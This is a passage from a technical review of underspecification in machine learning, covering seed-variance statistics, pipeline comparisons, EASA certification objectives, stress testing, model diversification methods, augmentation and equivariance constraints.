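If scores follow a bell curve, $(K-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, where $s$ is the standard deviation measured over $K$ runs and $\sigma$ the true one. For five runs, the 95% interval for the true spread is

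$$s\sqrt{\frac{4}{11.14}}\ \text{ to }\ s\sqrt{\frac{4}{0.484}},$$

or about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The measured value also tends to be too low, by 6% on average for five runs and 11% for three, and Ginjala and colleagues correct for this.

For rare defects, the formula for failure-free tests applies again, with training runs in place of test cases. If 10% of runs produce a model with a given defect, the chance that none of five runs produces it is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

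| Runs | True spread, as a multiple of the measured spread (95% interval) | Chance of missing a defect that 10% of runs have | Upper limit on the share of defective runs if none has the defect (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 12% | 14% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 0.2% | 5% |

It therefore takes 59 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs have the defect.

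The figures in the table assume that the runs are independent draws from the pipeline the manufacturer will use, and that the manufacturer fixed the number of runs in advance and dropped none. The defect columns also assume that the test catches the defect whenever it is present. If the test catches it in only 80% of defective models, the claim needs 74 clean runs.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve matters most when estimating their spread. Coakley and Gundersen found that scores across seeds often don't follow one, and a rare defect can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 10% of runs produce a model that fails on 20% of foggy scenes, and the rest produce models that fail on 2%. The true standard deviation is 5.4 percentage points. But in 59% of experiments with five runs, all five models are good, so the measured spread reflects only test noise and is close to zero on a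 large test. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends to 2.9 times the measured value, which here is still far below 5.4 points. A manufacturer should therefore look at the worst run as well as the standard deviation, and should not describe a small spread over five runs as evidence that bad runs are rare.

### Comparing an old pipeline with a new one

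A manufacturer that changes its pipeline may want to claim that the new version is better. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a run of the new pipeline beats a run of the old one, and accepting the improvement only if the evidence rules out 50% and is compatible with at least 75%. To keep false alarms and missed improvements both at 5%, the number of runs of each pipeline must be at least

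$$\left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\sqrt6\,(0.75-0.5)}\right)^2 \approx 29.$$

They advise pairing the runs by giving both pipelines the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds, so that variation from these shared sources cancels out of the difference. In their simulations, comparing one run of each pipeline falsely detected an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. With 50 runs, their test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

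Many comparisons in medical imaging are weak even before accounting for seed variance. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers carried more than a 5% risk that the method they declared better was not. Sanchez and colleagues built on this study by adding a seed standard deviation of 0.01 to each method. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in classification accuracy then left the risk above 5%. In segmentation, where the program outlines an organ or tumour, studies with fewer than 100 cases needed a lead of more than 0.04 on the Dice score to bring the risk down to 5%. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

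Running more seeds reduces the variance due to seeds, which a larger test set cannot do. If researchers average five runs of each method, this variance falls by a factor of five, and the smallest lead that could be distinguished from seed variation on an unlimited test set falls from about 0.023 to about 0.010. The claim is then about the average performance of the models each method produces. A hospital choosing between two finished products does not need to account for seed variance and should test both on the same patients.

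### Retraining, updates and fleets

The strongest use of multi-seed evidence is to predict the next model. If $K$ runs have average score $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, and scores follow a bell curve, the next run's score on the same test should fall within

$$\bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1K}$$

If failure rates across training seeds are roughly normally distributed, the failure rate of a new run should fall within $\bar{x} \pm t s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ 95% of the time, where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ existing runs and $t$ is 2.78 for five runs. If five runs have an average failure rate of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the next retrained model should have a failure rate between about 1.8% and 4.2%. A result outside that range would be a reason to look for an unintended change in the data or software.

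A low defect rate across a pipeline's training runs is less reassuring when the manufacturer retrains often. If 5% of runs have a defect and the manufacturer retrains every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve models has it is 46%, so the manufacturer still has to test each model.

Deployments differ in how many training runs they depend on. If 10,000 cars share identical weights, either every car has the defect or none does. A supplier that fine-tunes a separate model for each of 40 hospitals depends on 40 runs. If 5% of runs produce a defective model, it should expect two defective models and has an 87% chance of at least one. The supplier therefore needs to know the share of bad runs, while the carmaker needs to test the one model it deploys.

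Clean results from models trained the same way with other seeds only limit the chance that an untested model has a defect, so they don't show that the deployed weights are free of one. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise limit their method to people who control the training. When someone else supplies the model, the test data are the only source of variation left.

A small spread can also hide a fault that every run shares, as with the BERT models and passive sentences.

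### The cost for large models

Pretraining 59 copies of BERT on 16 chips would take about nine months at Sellam and colleagues' training speed, and BERT is very small by current standards. Developers of large models need designs that use less compute, but each of these omits some of what repeated pretraining would measure.

Tuning the settings once and reusing them saves the most. For 100 runs, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing with a fresh search for each run and 21 hours with a single search, a 51-fold saving. The cost is that all the runs share whatever was peculiar to that search, so their scores are correlated. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ scores has variance

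$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

As $k$ grows, the variance of the average approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With $\rho=0.1$, averaging ten runs is about as precise as averaging five independent ones, and no number of runs is more precise than ten independent ones. Varying more sources of randomness makes the average more accurate because it lowers $\rho$, even though it adds noise to each run. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, averaging any number of runs was at most about as precise as averaging two fully independent ones. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, the limit was between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

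Another option is to repeat only the fine-tuning. Picard did this on ImageNet with three pretrained networks and cautioned that it probably understates the variation, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. It is still the correct design for a manufacturer that always starts from the same downloaded model, until the supplier releases a new version.

A developer could also start several runs from a checkpoint saved partway through training. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances lose most of their effect soon after training begins, so these runs would probably be more alike than full reruns. Reusing the spread measured on a smaller model or in another study takes even less compute, but Ginjala and colleagues advise against it because the number of seeds their comparisons needed changed by more than a factor of two between two amounts of training data.

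A developer that can afford only one training run has no estimate of how much results vary across seeds, so its claims must be limited to the model it trained.

### What aviation regulators ask

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Three of the objectives concern training variance, meaning how much the trained model depends on the particular training data.

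| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL (supervised learning) | Account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing the type of model, and provide evidence that the training process is reproducible | Estimates of bias and variance from held-out data, repeated splits or resampling |
| LM-08 | Ensure that the chosen model's estimated bias and variance meet the requirements | The mean and variance of the error on the training data |
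| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effects of replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors; applicants may also consider random starting weights, the optimiser and tuning |

None of the three objectives sets a number of runs or a maximum spread, so an applicant could offer three runs or 59.

EASA connects "reproducible" in LM-07-SL with avoiding high variance, which suggests that it wants repeated training to give similar models. The word could also mean that rerunning training with the same seed gives bit-for-bit identical weights, but such a rerun would not show how much models vary between seeds.

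LM-08 is a weak check for deep networks. If a network fits all its training examples whatever its seed, the mean and variance of its training error across seeds are both zero. The two-cue classifier would therefore pass, although its accuracy in deployment can differ by 30 points between seeds.

LM-11 comes closest to a request for a multi-seed study, but varying the seed is optional. If Summers and Dinneen are right that a slight change to the data can act like a new seed, an applicant that only replaced data points would still measure the seed effect. To learn how much of the instability comes from the data, the applicant would need a second set of runs that differ only in seed.

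These objectives have limited legal status. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply them in individual certification projects. A 2022 EASA special condition for such projects, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, already referred to an earlier version of the concept paper. EASA also expected industry standards to add detail, including one that a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was writing. It ran a research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet the learning objectives, and lists the robustness of learning algorithms among the project's subjects.

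Formal rules are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still listed both documents as proposals.

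An applicant could meet the purpose of LM-11 with 20 runs that differ only in seed and 20 that also have part of the training data replaced, all scored on the same held-out and stress tests. The applicant would report the seed spread, the worst run, the test-sampling interval and the certified model's results separately. If none of the 20 seed-only runs had a given defect, the applicant could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of rebuilds on the same data would have it.

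## Stress tests: detecting differences and choosing among models

A study of 20 seeds can reveal variation only in the behaviour that its tests measure. If the manufacturer scores all 20 models on held-out data alone, their scores will differ little even when some of them fail in fog. Stress tests measure more kinds of behaviour, but each one covers only a behaviour that somebody thought to test.

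### From a written requirement to a test

D'Amour and colleagues treat a requirement as a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can disprove. The maker of a skin-lesion classifier might write three such statements, each leading to a different kind of stress test.

| Requirement | Kind of test | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier detects at least 90% of melanomas in every skin type | Stratified | Splits the test images by skin type and scores each group separately |
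| Accuracy falls by no more than two points on any camera the manual allows | Shifted | Collects new images with each camera and scores them |
| Surgical ink around a mole does not change the answer | Contrastive | Photographs each mole with and without ink and counts the answers that change |

A vaguer requirement, such as "robust to different cameras", can't become a test until someone decides which cameras and how much loss is acceptable.

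The stratified test may need far more images than the manufacturer has. A classifier that misses 10% of melanomas has just under a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so the manufacturer needs at least 29 melanomas from each skin type. If one image in 50 shows a melanoma and a skin type makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would have to contain about 29,000 images. Even then, a classifier that catches 95% of melanomas would pass only 23% of the time, because the test allows no misses. Seeking out images from small groups would reduce the number of images needed.

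Small groups also make it hard to tell whether models really differ. For their ten dermatology models, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied across the models within each random group. For skin type IV, with 798 images, only about 3% of shuffles gave as much variation as the real grouping. Chance easily explained the variation in the other three types they examined. With four groups, there is an 11% chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck, so the result is mainly a reason to collect more type IV images.

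For a shifted test, the developer can alter every test image in the same way or collect new data with a different instrument or procedure. An average score may not reveal differences between models. Two of the retinal models had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

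Contrastive tests are efficient because each input serves as its own comparison. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 mole images right without ink and 820 of 1,000 right with it. If the two sets show different moles, the standard error of the three-point difference is about 1.7 points, so the drop could be chance. If they show the same moles, and adding ink makes 45 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the drop is clear.

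A contrastive test of an invariance requirement doesn't need labels, since the tester only counts changed answers. But a classifier that calls every mole benign would pass, so the manufacturer also has to test accuracy.

A stress test can also produce a score instead of checking whether answers change. In the gender test on 100 BERT models, D'Amour and colleagues used each model's sentence-similarity ratings to calculate how strongly it linked each profession with women rather than men. They then correlated these scores with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all 100 did about equally well on the ordinary test.

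### Detecting, selecting and certifying

A developer can use a stress test for three purposes, which need different models, different cases and different standards.

| Purpose | Models tested | Result that matters | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect underspecification | Several with equal held-out scores | Whether they differ by more than chance | Any that probe the behaviour, even artificial ones |
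| Select a model | The candidates | Which one does best | Ones similar to those in use |
| Provide evidence for certification | The certified model | Whether it meets a limit set in advance | New ones that played no part in development |

The sentence-similarity test is good for detection because it shows that the pipeline doesn't determine how much a model relies on gender, even if no user would ever compare those sentences. It doesn't measure how often a particular model would make a harmful error. The model that scores best on a selection test may still be unacceptable, because all the candidates may be poor.

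The purposes are easy to confuse because one test can serve all of them in turn. A developer runs a pixelation test on 50 networks, sees a large spread, ships the best network and reports its pixelation score. As with any best-of-several score, part of the lead is probably luck. If true accuracies and test noise both follow bell curves, the winner's expected true accuracy is

$$\bar a+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,(\text{score}-\bar a),$$

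where $\bar a$ is the average accuracy of the candidates, $\sigma_a$ the seed spread in true accuracy and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ the noise in each score.

The 50 ResNet-50 networks averaged 19.7% accuracy on strongly pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. If the developer tests them on 100 images and the networks' errors are independent, sampling noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The top-scoring network would typically score about 30%, but its true accuracy would be only about 22.5%. On 50,000 images the noise falls to about 0.2 points, and the top score would overstate that network's true accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average.

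A very large test therefore limits this kind of luck, but it can't correct for tuning the model to the test. If the developer changes the training settings after each pixelation result, the final model may suit this program's way of pixelating images and do worse on images from a cheap camera. Training on the tested shift creates the same problem. Researchers can also collectively tailor their methods to a test. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) that methods rarely get published unless they improve a benchmark's test score. They cite a review in which every method tested lost its advantage without heavy tuning on shifted data.

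The fresh test should therefore contain new cases for the same requirement, preferably from another source. For example, Teney and colleagues chose whichever of their own models best recognised objects in paintings, then tested it on photographs from a different dataset. The improvement carried over, with an AUROC of 79.7% against 74.6% for the best model from ordinary training.

### Passing one test says little about another

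D'Amour and colleagues tested whether a model that passes several stress tests is generally robust and will pass others. They scored 100 BERT models for the sentence-pair task of McCoy and colleagues on HANS and on 11 other tests, which used things like spelling errors, antonyms and added meaningless phrases. They ranked the models on each test and correlated the rankings.

The correlations were mostly weak. The table shows what some of them would mean for a model in the top half on one test, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

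| Tests compared | Rank correlation | Chance of being in the top half on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the spelling test | 0.8 | 80% |
| Added negation and word overlap | 0.5 | 67% |
| HANS and word overlap | 0.2 | 56% |
| HANS and antonyms | 0.0 | 50% |

HANS scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on every other test. This was true even of the word-overlap test, although HANS was also designed to expose shortcuts based on shared words. A model's HANS score therefore barely helps predict how it ranks on the other tests. The pattern was similar for image networks but less certain, because with 50 networks a true correlation of nearly 0.3 could easily be measured as zero, and noise in the test scores also weakens correlations.

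If behaviours vary independently, the number of tests has to grow with the number of behaviours. If a safety case relies on ten behaviours, each present in 90% of near-optimal models, only 35% of those models have all ten. A model that passes tests for five of them still has a 41% chance of lacking at least one of the other five.

Testing all ten behaviours is feasible if each has its own set of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, so ten behaviours need 3,000 and fifty need 15,000. The manufacturer doesn't have to tighten the confidence level as it adds tests, because it claims success only if the model passes every one. But ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, darkness and a new camera, form 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination to the same standard would take over 300,000 cases.

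Finding a model that passes can also require training many models. If each of the ten behaviours appears independently in only half of the models, the developer should expect to train about 1,000 models to get one that has all ten.

### Simulated, real and unforeseen shifts

Simulated shifts are easy to produce because a program can pixelate every labelled image in a test set and the labels remain correct. But the choice of simulation affects what the developer finds. The table gives the seed spreads, in percentage points, that D'Amour and colleagues measured. The simulated damage was at the benchmark's highest intensity level, and ObjectNet contains real photographs.

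| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Pixelation separated the ResNet-50 networks best, but contrast separated the BiT models best, so a developer can't rely on one simulation for every pipeline. The real shift produced a much smaller spread than the worst simulation, though the spread was still too large to be due to chance in both families. Strong simulated damage is therefore a sensitive way to detect underspecification, but it can exaggerate how much the random seed will matter in deployment.

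A simulation can also change more than the tester intends. In the kidney-injury experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tried to alter only hospital routine by moving patients' records to a different time of day and removing blood tests that weren't needed to diagnose the condition. But kidney function varies over the day, and the removed results carry medical information, as the researchers acknowledge, so a changed prediction was not always a mistake. Differences between the models still show that the seed matters, because every model received the same altered records.

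Real data from the intended conditions are better evidence for certifying a model than simulations, which are most useful for finding out what data to collect. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing tests around each application's requirements instead of standardising on particular benchmarks. They see coverage as a major difficulty because a medical model may have to work across different years, patient groups and hospital routines, depending on where doctors use it.

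Stress tests cover only shifts that someone anticipated. In the random-features network, each model had its own damaging shift, so no short fixed list of tests would have found them all. A manufacturer can limit where people use the device and monitor it for unfamiliar conditions. It can also collect unlabelled data from a new site and look for cases on which equally good models disagree. This can reveal a problem without anyone identifying the shift in advance, but only if the models' predictions differ on the affected cases.

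### Training models to disagree

Retraining with new seeds may not produce models that rely on different features. Teney and colleagues made images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 picture. In the training images, every block indicated the correct label. They trained 32 ordinary networks with different seeds and tested them on each block separately by randomising the other three. The best network scored 99.7% when only the digit was informative, but no network did noticeably better than chance on any other block.

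This complicates the retraining check for structural failure, because a uniform failure across seeds doesn't prove that the data are at fault. All 32 networks fail in the same way when the digit is misleading, which makes the fault look structural. But the training data didn't favour the digit over the other blocks, and a model that used the clothing could also have fitted the training labels. The optimiser favoured the digit because it is the easiest to learn.

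Three methods add a term to the training objective that pushes models apart. Teney and colleagues train a collection of models together and minimise

$$\sum_i R(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla f_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla f_j(h_k),$$

where $R$ is the training loss, $h_k$ is the network's internal representation of training example $k$, and the gradient $\nabla f_i$ shows which features most affect model $i$'s answer. The second term is large when two models rely on the same features. For linear two-cue classifiers the gradient is just the weights, so models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) get a penalty of 4. One that uses only shape and one that uses only texture get 0.

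The other two methods use unlabelled data from the new conditions. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains a first model normally and then a second one that must fit the training labels but contradict the first on the unlabelled cases. For a yes-or-no task, the penalty on each unlabelled case is

$$-\log\left(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right),$$

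where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' probabilities of "yes". The bracket is the chance that the two answers differ if each model answers at random according to its own probability. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that in a case much like the two-cue classifier, where the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof needs unlabelled cases in which the two cues conflict.

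Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that contradiction is the wrong target, because a model that always gives the opposite answer relies on exactly the same features. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. It makes the heads' answers on unlabelled data statistically independent by minimising their mutual information,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\right),$$

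which is zero when knowing one head's answer says nothing about the other's. An optional extra term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled case.

### Results and the cost of choosing

The table compares ordinary training with the best model from each method.

| Method and task | Ordinary training | Diverse models |
|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues: four-block images, best of 32 on each block, averaged | 62.7% | 76.9% |
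| Teney and colleagues: recognising activities in unfamiliar places, best of 64 | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| D-BAT: tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| D-BAT: household objects in a new style of image | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| DivDis: birds on misleading backgrounds, worst group, better of two | 36.0% | 82.4% |

The gains are largest where a misleading cue predicts the training labels perfectly, as in the bird task, where every training image showed water birds on water and land birds on land. They can be negligible elsewhere. The 0.7-point gain on household objects is within the variation between runs, and existing regularisers almost exactly matched the 2.2-point gain on activities. In a task on celebrity photographs, DivDis reached only 55% accuracy for the worst group. A rival method reached 81% when its developers tuned it with group labels, but 41% without them.

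The Camelyon17 result used unlabelled images from the same hospital as the test data. When the unlabelled images came from another hospital, D-BAT scored 88.8%. This figure is more realistic for a manufacturer that can't collect data from every hospital before release.

Someone still has to choose the right model. Teney and colleagues report the model that scores best on the shifted test itself, which gives an upper bound for any selection method. They stress that held-out data can't identify this model, so extra information is needed. Lee and colleagues get it by labelling the cases on which the heads disagree most. If the heads disagree on 10% of cases, 16 randomly chosen cases would include only one or two, on average, that could separate them. With 16 disputed cases and a head that is right on 80% of such cases, a majority count would pick that head 99% of the time. On the bird task,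 DivDis with four labels beat two fine-tuning methods with 128.

Those labels are useful only for selection. Disputed cases are not a random sample, so a head's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its failure rate in use. Even 16 random cases without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 17%, at 95% confidence.

### Dependence on unlabelled data and architecture

Diversification methods replace some arbitrary choices with others. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading cue gave the right answer in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the cue was always wrong, since contradicting the first model was then always correct. DivDis, which trains models to make independent predictions, worked best when the cue was right half the time, as expected. Away from these proportions,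 accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A developer can't measure how often the cue is right without knowing the cue or having labels.

Architecture and pretraining mattered too. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and the best choice on one dataset was not the best on another. In one D-BAT experiment, a simple network scored 89% and a ResNet-18 scored 57%. With different unlabelled data, the simple network fell to 55% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77%.

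Training more models didn't help D-BAT on the bird task, where it scored 57.1% with two, three, four or five models. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that any of the models is accurate. For example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" for both of two new cases. Three models that answer no–no, no–yes and yes–no agree with each other on at most half the cases, but none is right more than half the time. Teney and colleagues did see gains from larger collections of models on the four-block images, where they knew that four useful cues existed.

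Another weakness is that the second model may disagree with the first without learning a new feature. If every unlabelled image has a hospital's watermark, the model can keep using the old feature and reverse its answer whenever the watermark is present. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

It is not yet known whether newer methods avoid these problems. Work on a related task, learning to ignore misleading cues, suggests that developers may gain more from varied data than from extra models. In artificial experiments, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that making the training environments more varied raised accuracy at identifying the right features from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many samples also helped, but less so when the environments were already varied.

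## Narrowing the set with invariances, data augmentation and domain constraints

A developer who can state a required behaviour can change the pipeline so that it favours models with that behaviour, or so that it can't return any others. The developer then doesn't have to train many models and hope that one of them has it.

### What a requirement does to the near-optimal set

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be all the models that meet a requirement, for instance that surgical ink must not change a skin-lesion classifier's answer. Of the near-optimal set, the requirement leaves

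$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon \cap \mathcal{C},$$

the models that are both near-optimal and unaffected by ink. Every further requirement either removes more models or changes nothing.

If the intersection contains at least one model, the developer can meet the requirement with an expected loss within ε of the best. If the intersection is empty, the developer has to give up either the requirement or some held-out performance. D'Amour and colleagues therefore argue that constraints should not reduce held-out performance when underspecification is the main problem. They cite work by Webster and colleagues, who reduced the reliance of BERT-based models on gender with little or no loss in performance.

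As with the fairness constraint, removing the most accurate models can also add others to the set if the developer then measures the tolerance from the best remaining model.

### Training on altered examples

In data augmentation, the developer trains on altered copies of the examples and keeps their original labels. If $T$ is a random alteration, the pipeline minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(TX),Y)],$$

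where the average covers both the examples and the alterations. The developer needs a program that makes the alteration and a good reason to believe that it never changes the correct label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as removing features, and add that it helps a model in new conditions if the developer happens to cancel the cues that change there.

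Data augmentation can weaken a misleading cue without removing it. Suppose 50% of the melanomas in the training images have ink around them and 10% of the benign moles do, so ink is five times as common on melanomas. If the developer draws artificial ink on a random half of all the images, the shares become 75% and 55%. Ink is still 1.4 times as common on melanomas, so a model can still gain a little from using it. To remove the cue, the developer could draw ink on 44% of the unmarked benign moles and on no melanomas, which brings both shares to 50%. But the artificial ink would have to look exactly like real ink, or the model could learn that artificial ink means "benign".

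Augmentation makes a model less sensitive to the alterations sampled during training, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image, and the size of the effect has to be measured. *SEIS* (2026) compared image networks trained with and without random geometric distortions, scoring how well each network's internal representation follows a distortion of the image. Augmentation raised the score from about 0.45 to about 0.62.

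The existing exact results concern averages over many networks, so they give no guarantee to a manufacturer that ships a single network. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, build on proofs that an infinitely large ensemble trained with augmentation is exactly equivariant to the symmetry sampled by the augmentation. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) tests this with 1,000 small digit-reading networks, and predicts that the symmetry will appear only if the shape of the networks' filters also has it.

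### Penalising a changed answer

A consistency penalty puts the invariance requirement into the training objective directly:

$$R(f)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[d(f(X),f(TX))],$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the model's answers to the original and the altered input, and λ sets how much a change in the answer counts. Like a contrastive test, the second term needs no labels, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images from a new hospital. It doesn't measure accuracy, which is the job of the first term.

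The effect of λ depends on whether the cue carries information that the model can't get elsewhere. In the two-cue classifier, a penalty on changes in texture would push the texture weight towards zero without costing any accuracy. The linear example of an inverse relationship between held-out and shifted performance behaves differently. There, a reliable feature $x$ gives a squared error of 1 by itself, and a second feature $s$ reduces the held-out error to 0.2 but becomes much noisier in use. The model is $x+w(s-x)$, so changing $s$ by one unit changes the answer by $w$. With a squared-distance penalty, the training objective is

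$$(1-w)^2+0.25\,w^2+\lambda w^2,$$

and the best weight is $w=1/(1.25+\lambda)$.

| λ | Weight on the unreliable feature | Held-out error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who tunes λ by the held-out score will set it to zero and lose the protection. The value has to come from the requirement or from data collected under the shift.

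*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed penalty with a hard limit. A generative model learns from unlabelled data how images vary between settings such as hospitals, and training enforces invariance to those variations as a constraint. Such methods raise λ while the model exceeds the limit and lower it once the model complies. An assessor can check a limit such as "the answer may change by at most 0.01 on average" against a written requirement, but can't do the same with "λ = 10". The limit applies to an average over training data, so single cases can still exceed it. The method also depends on how well the generative model imitates the real variation.

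### Building a symmetry into the network

Some requirements can hold whatever the weights are. Suppose that turning a photograph of a mole by 90 degrees must not change the answer. If $r$ is a quarter turn and $f$ is any network, the developer can deploy

$$\bar f(x)=\tfrac14\left(f(x)+f(rx)+f(r^2x)+f(r^3x)\right).$$

If the network assigns melanoma probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 to the four orientations of a mole photograph, the deployed system averages them and returns 0.4 for every orientation, because turning the photograph only changes the order of the terms. Equivariant architectures build the symmetry into the layers instead. When the input is transformed, their outputs change in a prescribed way, so $f(gx)=\rho(g)f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in the chosen group, where $\rho(g)$ is the matching change in the output. For a classifier, $\rho(g)$ is usually the identity,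 so the output stays the same.

The guarantee covers every input, including foggy and pixelated ones, and every seed, apart from rounding errors. It doesn't cover a turn of 30 degrees if the group contains only quarter turns. The symmetry must also hold for the task, because a network that gives the same answer for every rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9. The method also requires the transformations to form a group, so each one must have an inverse. Drawing ink on skin has no inverse, because no program can recover the skin under the ink, so the developer would have to use augmentation, a penalty or cropping instead.

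*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, the preprint with the robot that pushes a block, also measured how well networks predict the next state of a scene. If the symmetry acts on the network's internal representation as a rotation, it preserves lengths, so for a prediction $F$ and a true next state $E$,

$$\lVert \rho(g)F-\rho(g)E\rVert=\lVert F-E\rVert.$$

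The error must therefore be the same in every orientation. The table gives the error in the worst unfamiliar orientation divided by the error in the familiar ones.

| Network | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|
| Rotation built in | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, two dimensions | 12.7 |
| Ordinary, three dimensions | 17.2 |
| Ordinary, augmented with rotations from the whole group | 1.06 to 1.46 |

The first three figures are medians over five seeds. The study is weak evidence about practice because one person ran it at small scale on a laptop. As the preprint points out, the equation guarantees the ratio of 1.00, so measuring it only checks the code. The comparison between ordinary training and augmentation is more informative because neither result was certain in advance. It suggests that augmentation can achieve most of the benefit when the developer can sample every transformation that matters.

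Building in a symmetry makes a network's error equal across orientations, but not necessarily low. In three dimensions the symmetric network's error was about 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1, and on familiar orientations it did no better than the larger ordinary network. The seed can still affect the error that all orientations share. Dong and colleagues describe the choice between building in a symmetry and learning it from augmented data as an ongoing debate.

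### Monotonicity and physical knowledge

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. A lender may require that a missed payment never improves an applicant's score, which for a smooth model means

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\ge 0$$

for the risk $f$ and the number of missed payments $x_j$. A linear model meets this if the weight on $x_j$ isn't negative. A neural network meets it if its activation functions never decrease and no weight on any path from $x_j$ to the output is negative. The guarantee then holds for every applicant, though a network built this way can represent fewer functions.

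A monotonicity constraint rules out only effects in the wrong direction, so a credit model that ignores missed payments satisfies it. The constraint also covers only comparisons between applicants who are identical in every other respect, whereas a missed payment usually comes with other changes. An intuitive constraint can conflict with the data. For example, hospital records may show that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often, because doctors treat them more intensively. A model constrained to treat asthma as a risk factor would then do worse on held-out records but might be much safer for deciding whom to admit.

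Physical constraints work in a similar way, but a constraint narrows the set usefully only if it separates models that would behave differently in use. In the SIR model, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people always add up to the population. The forecast with a peak of 30% and the one with a peak of 4.5% both satisfy this conservation law, so it removes neither. Measuring the infectious period, $D$, can separate them. Early case counts fix the growth rate at 0.2 a day, which makes $R_0 = 1+0.2D$. If clinical studies put $D$ between 9 and 11 days, $R_0$ lies between 2.8 and 3.2 and the peak between about 27% and 32%, which rules out the 4.5% forecast.

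### Removing a cue from the kidney-injury model

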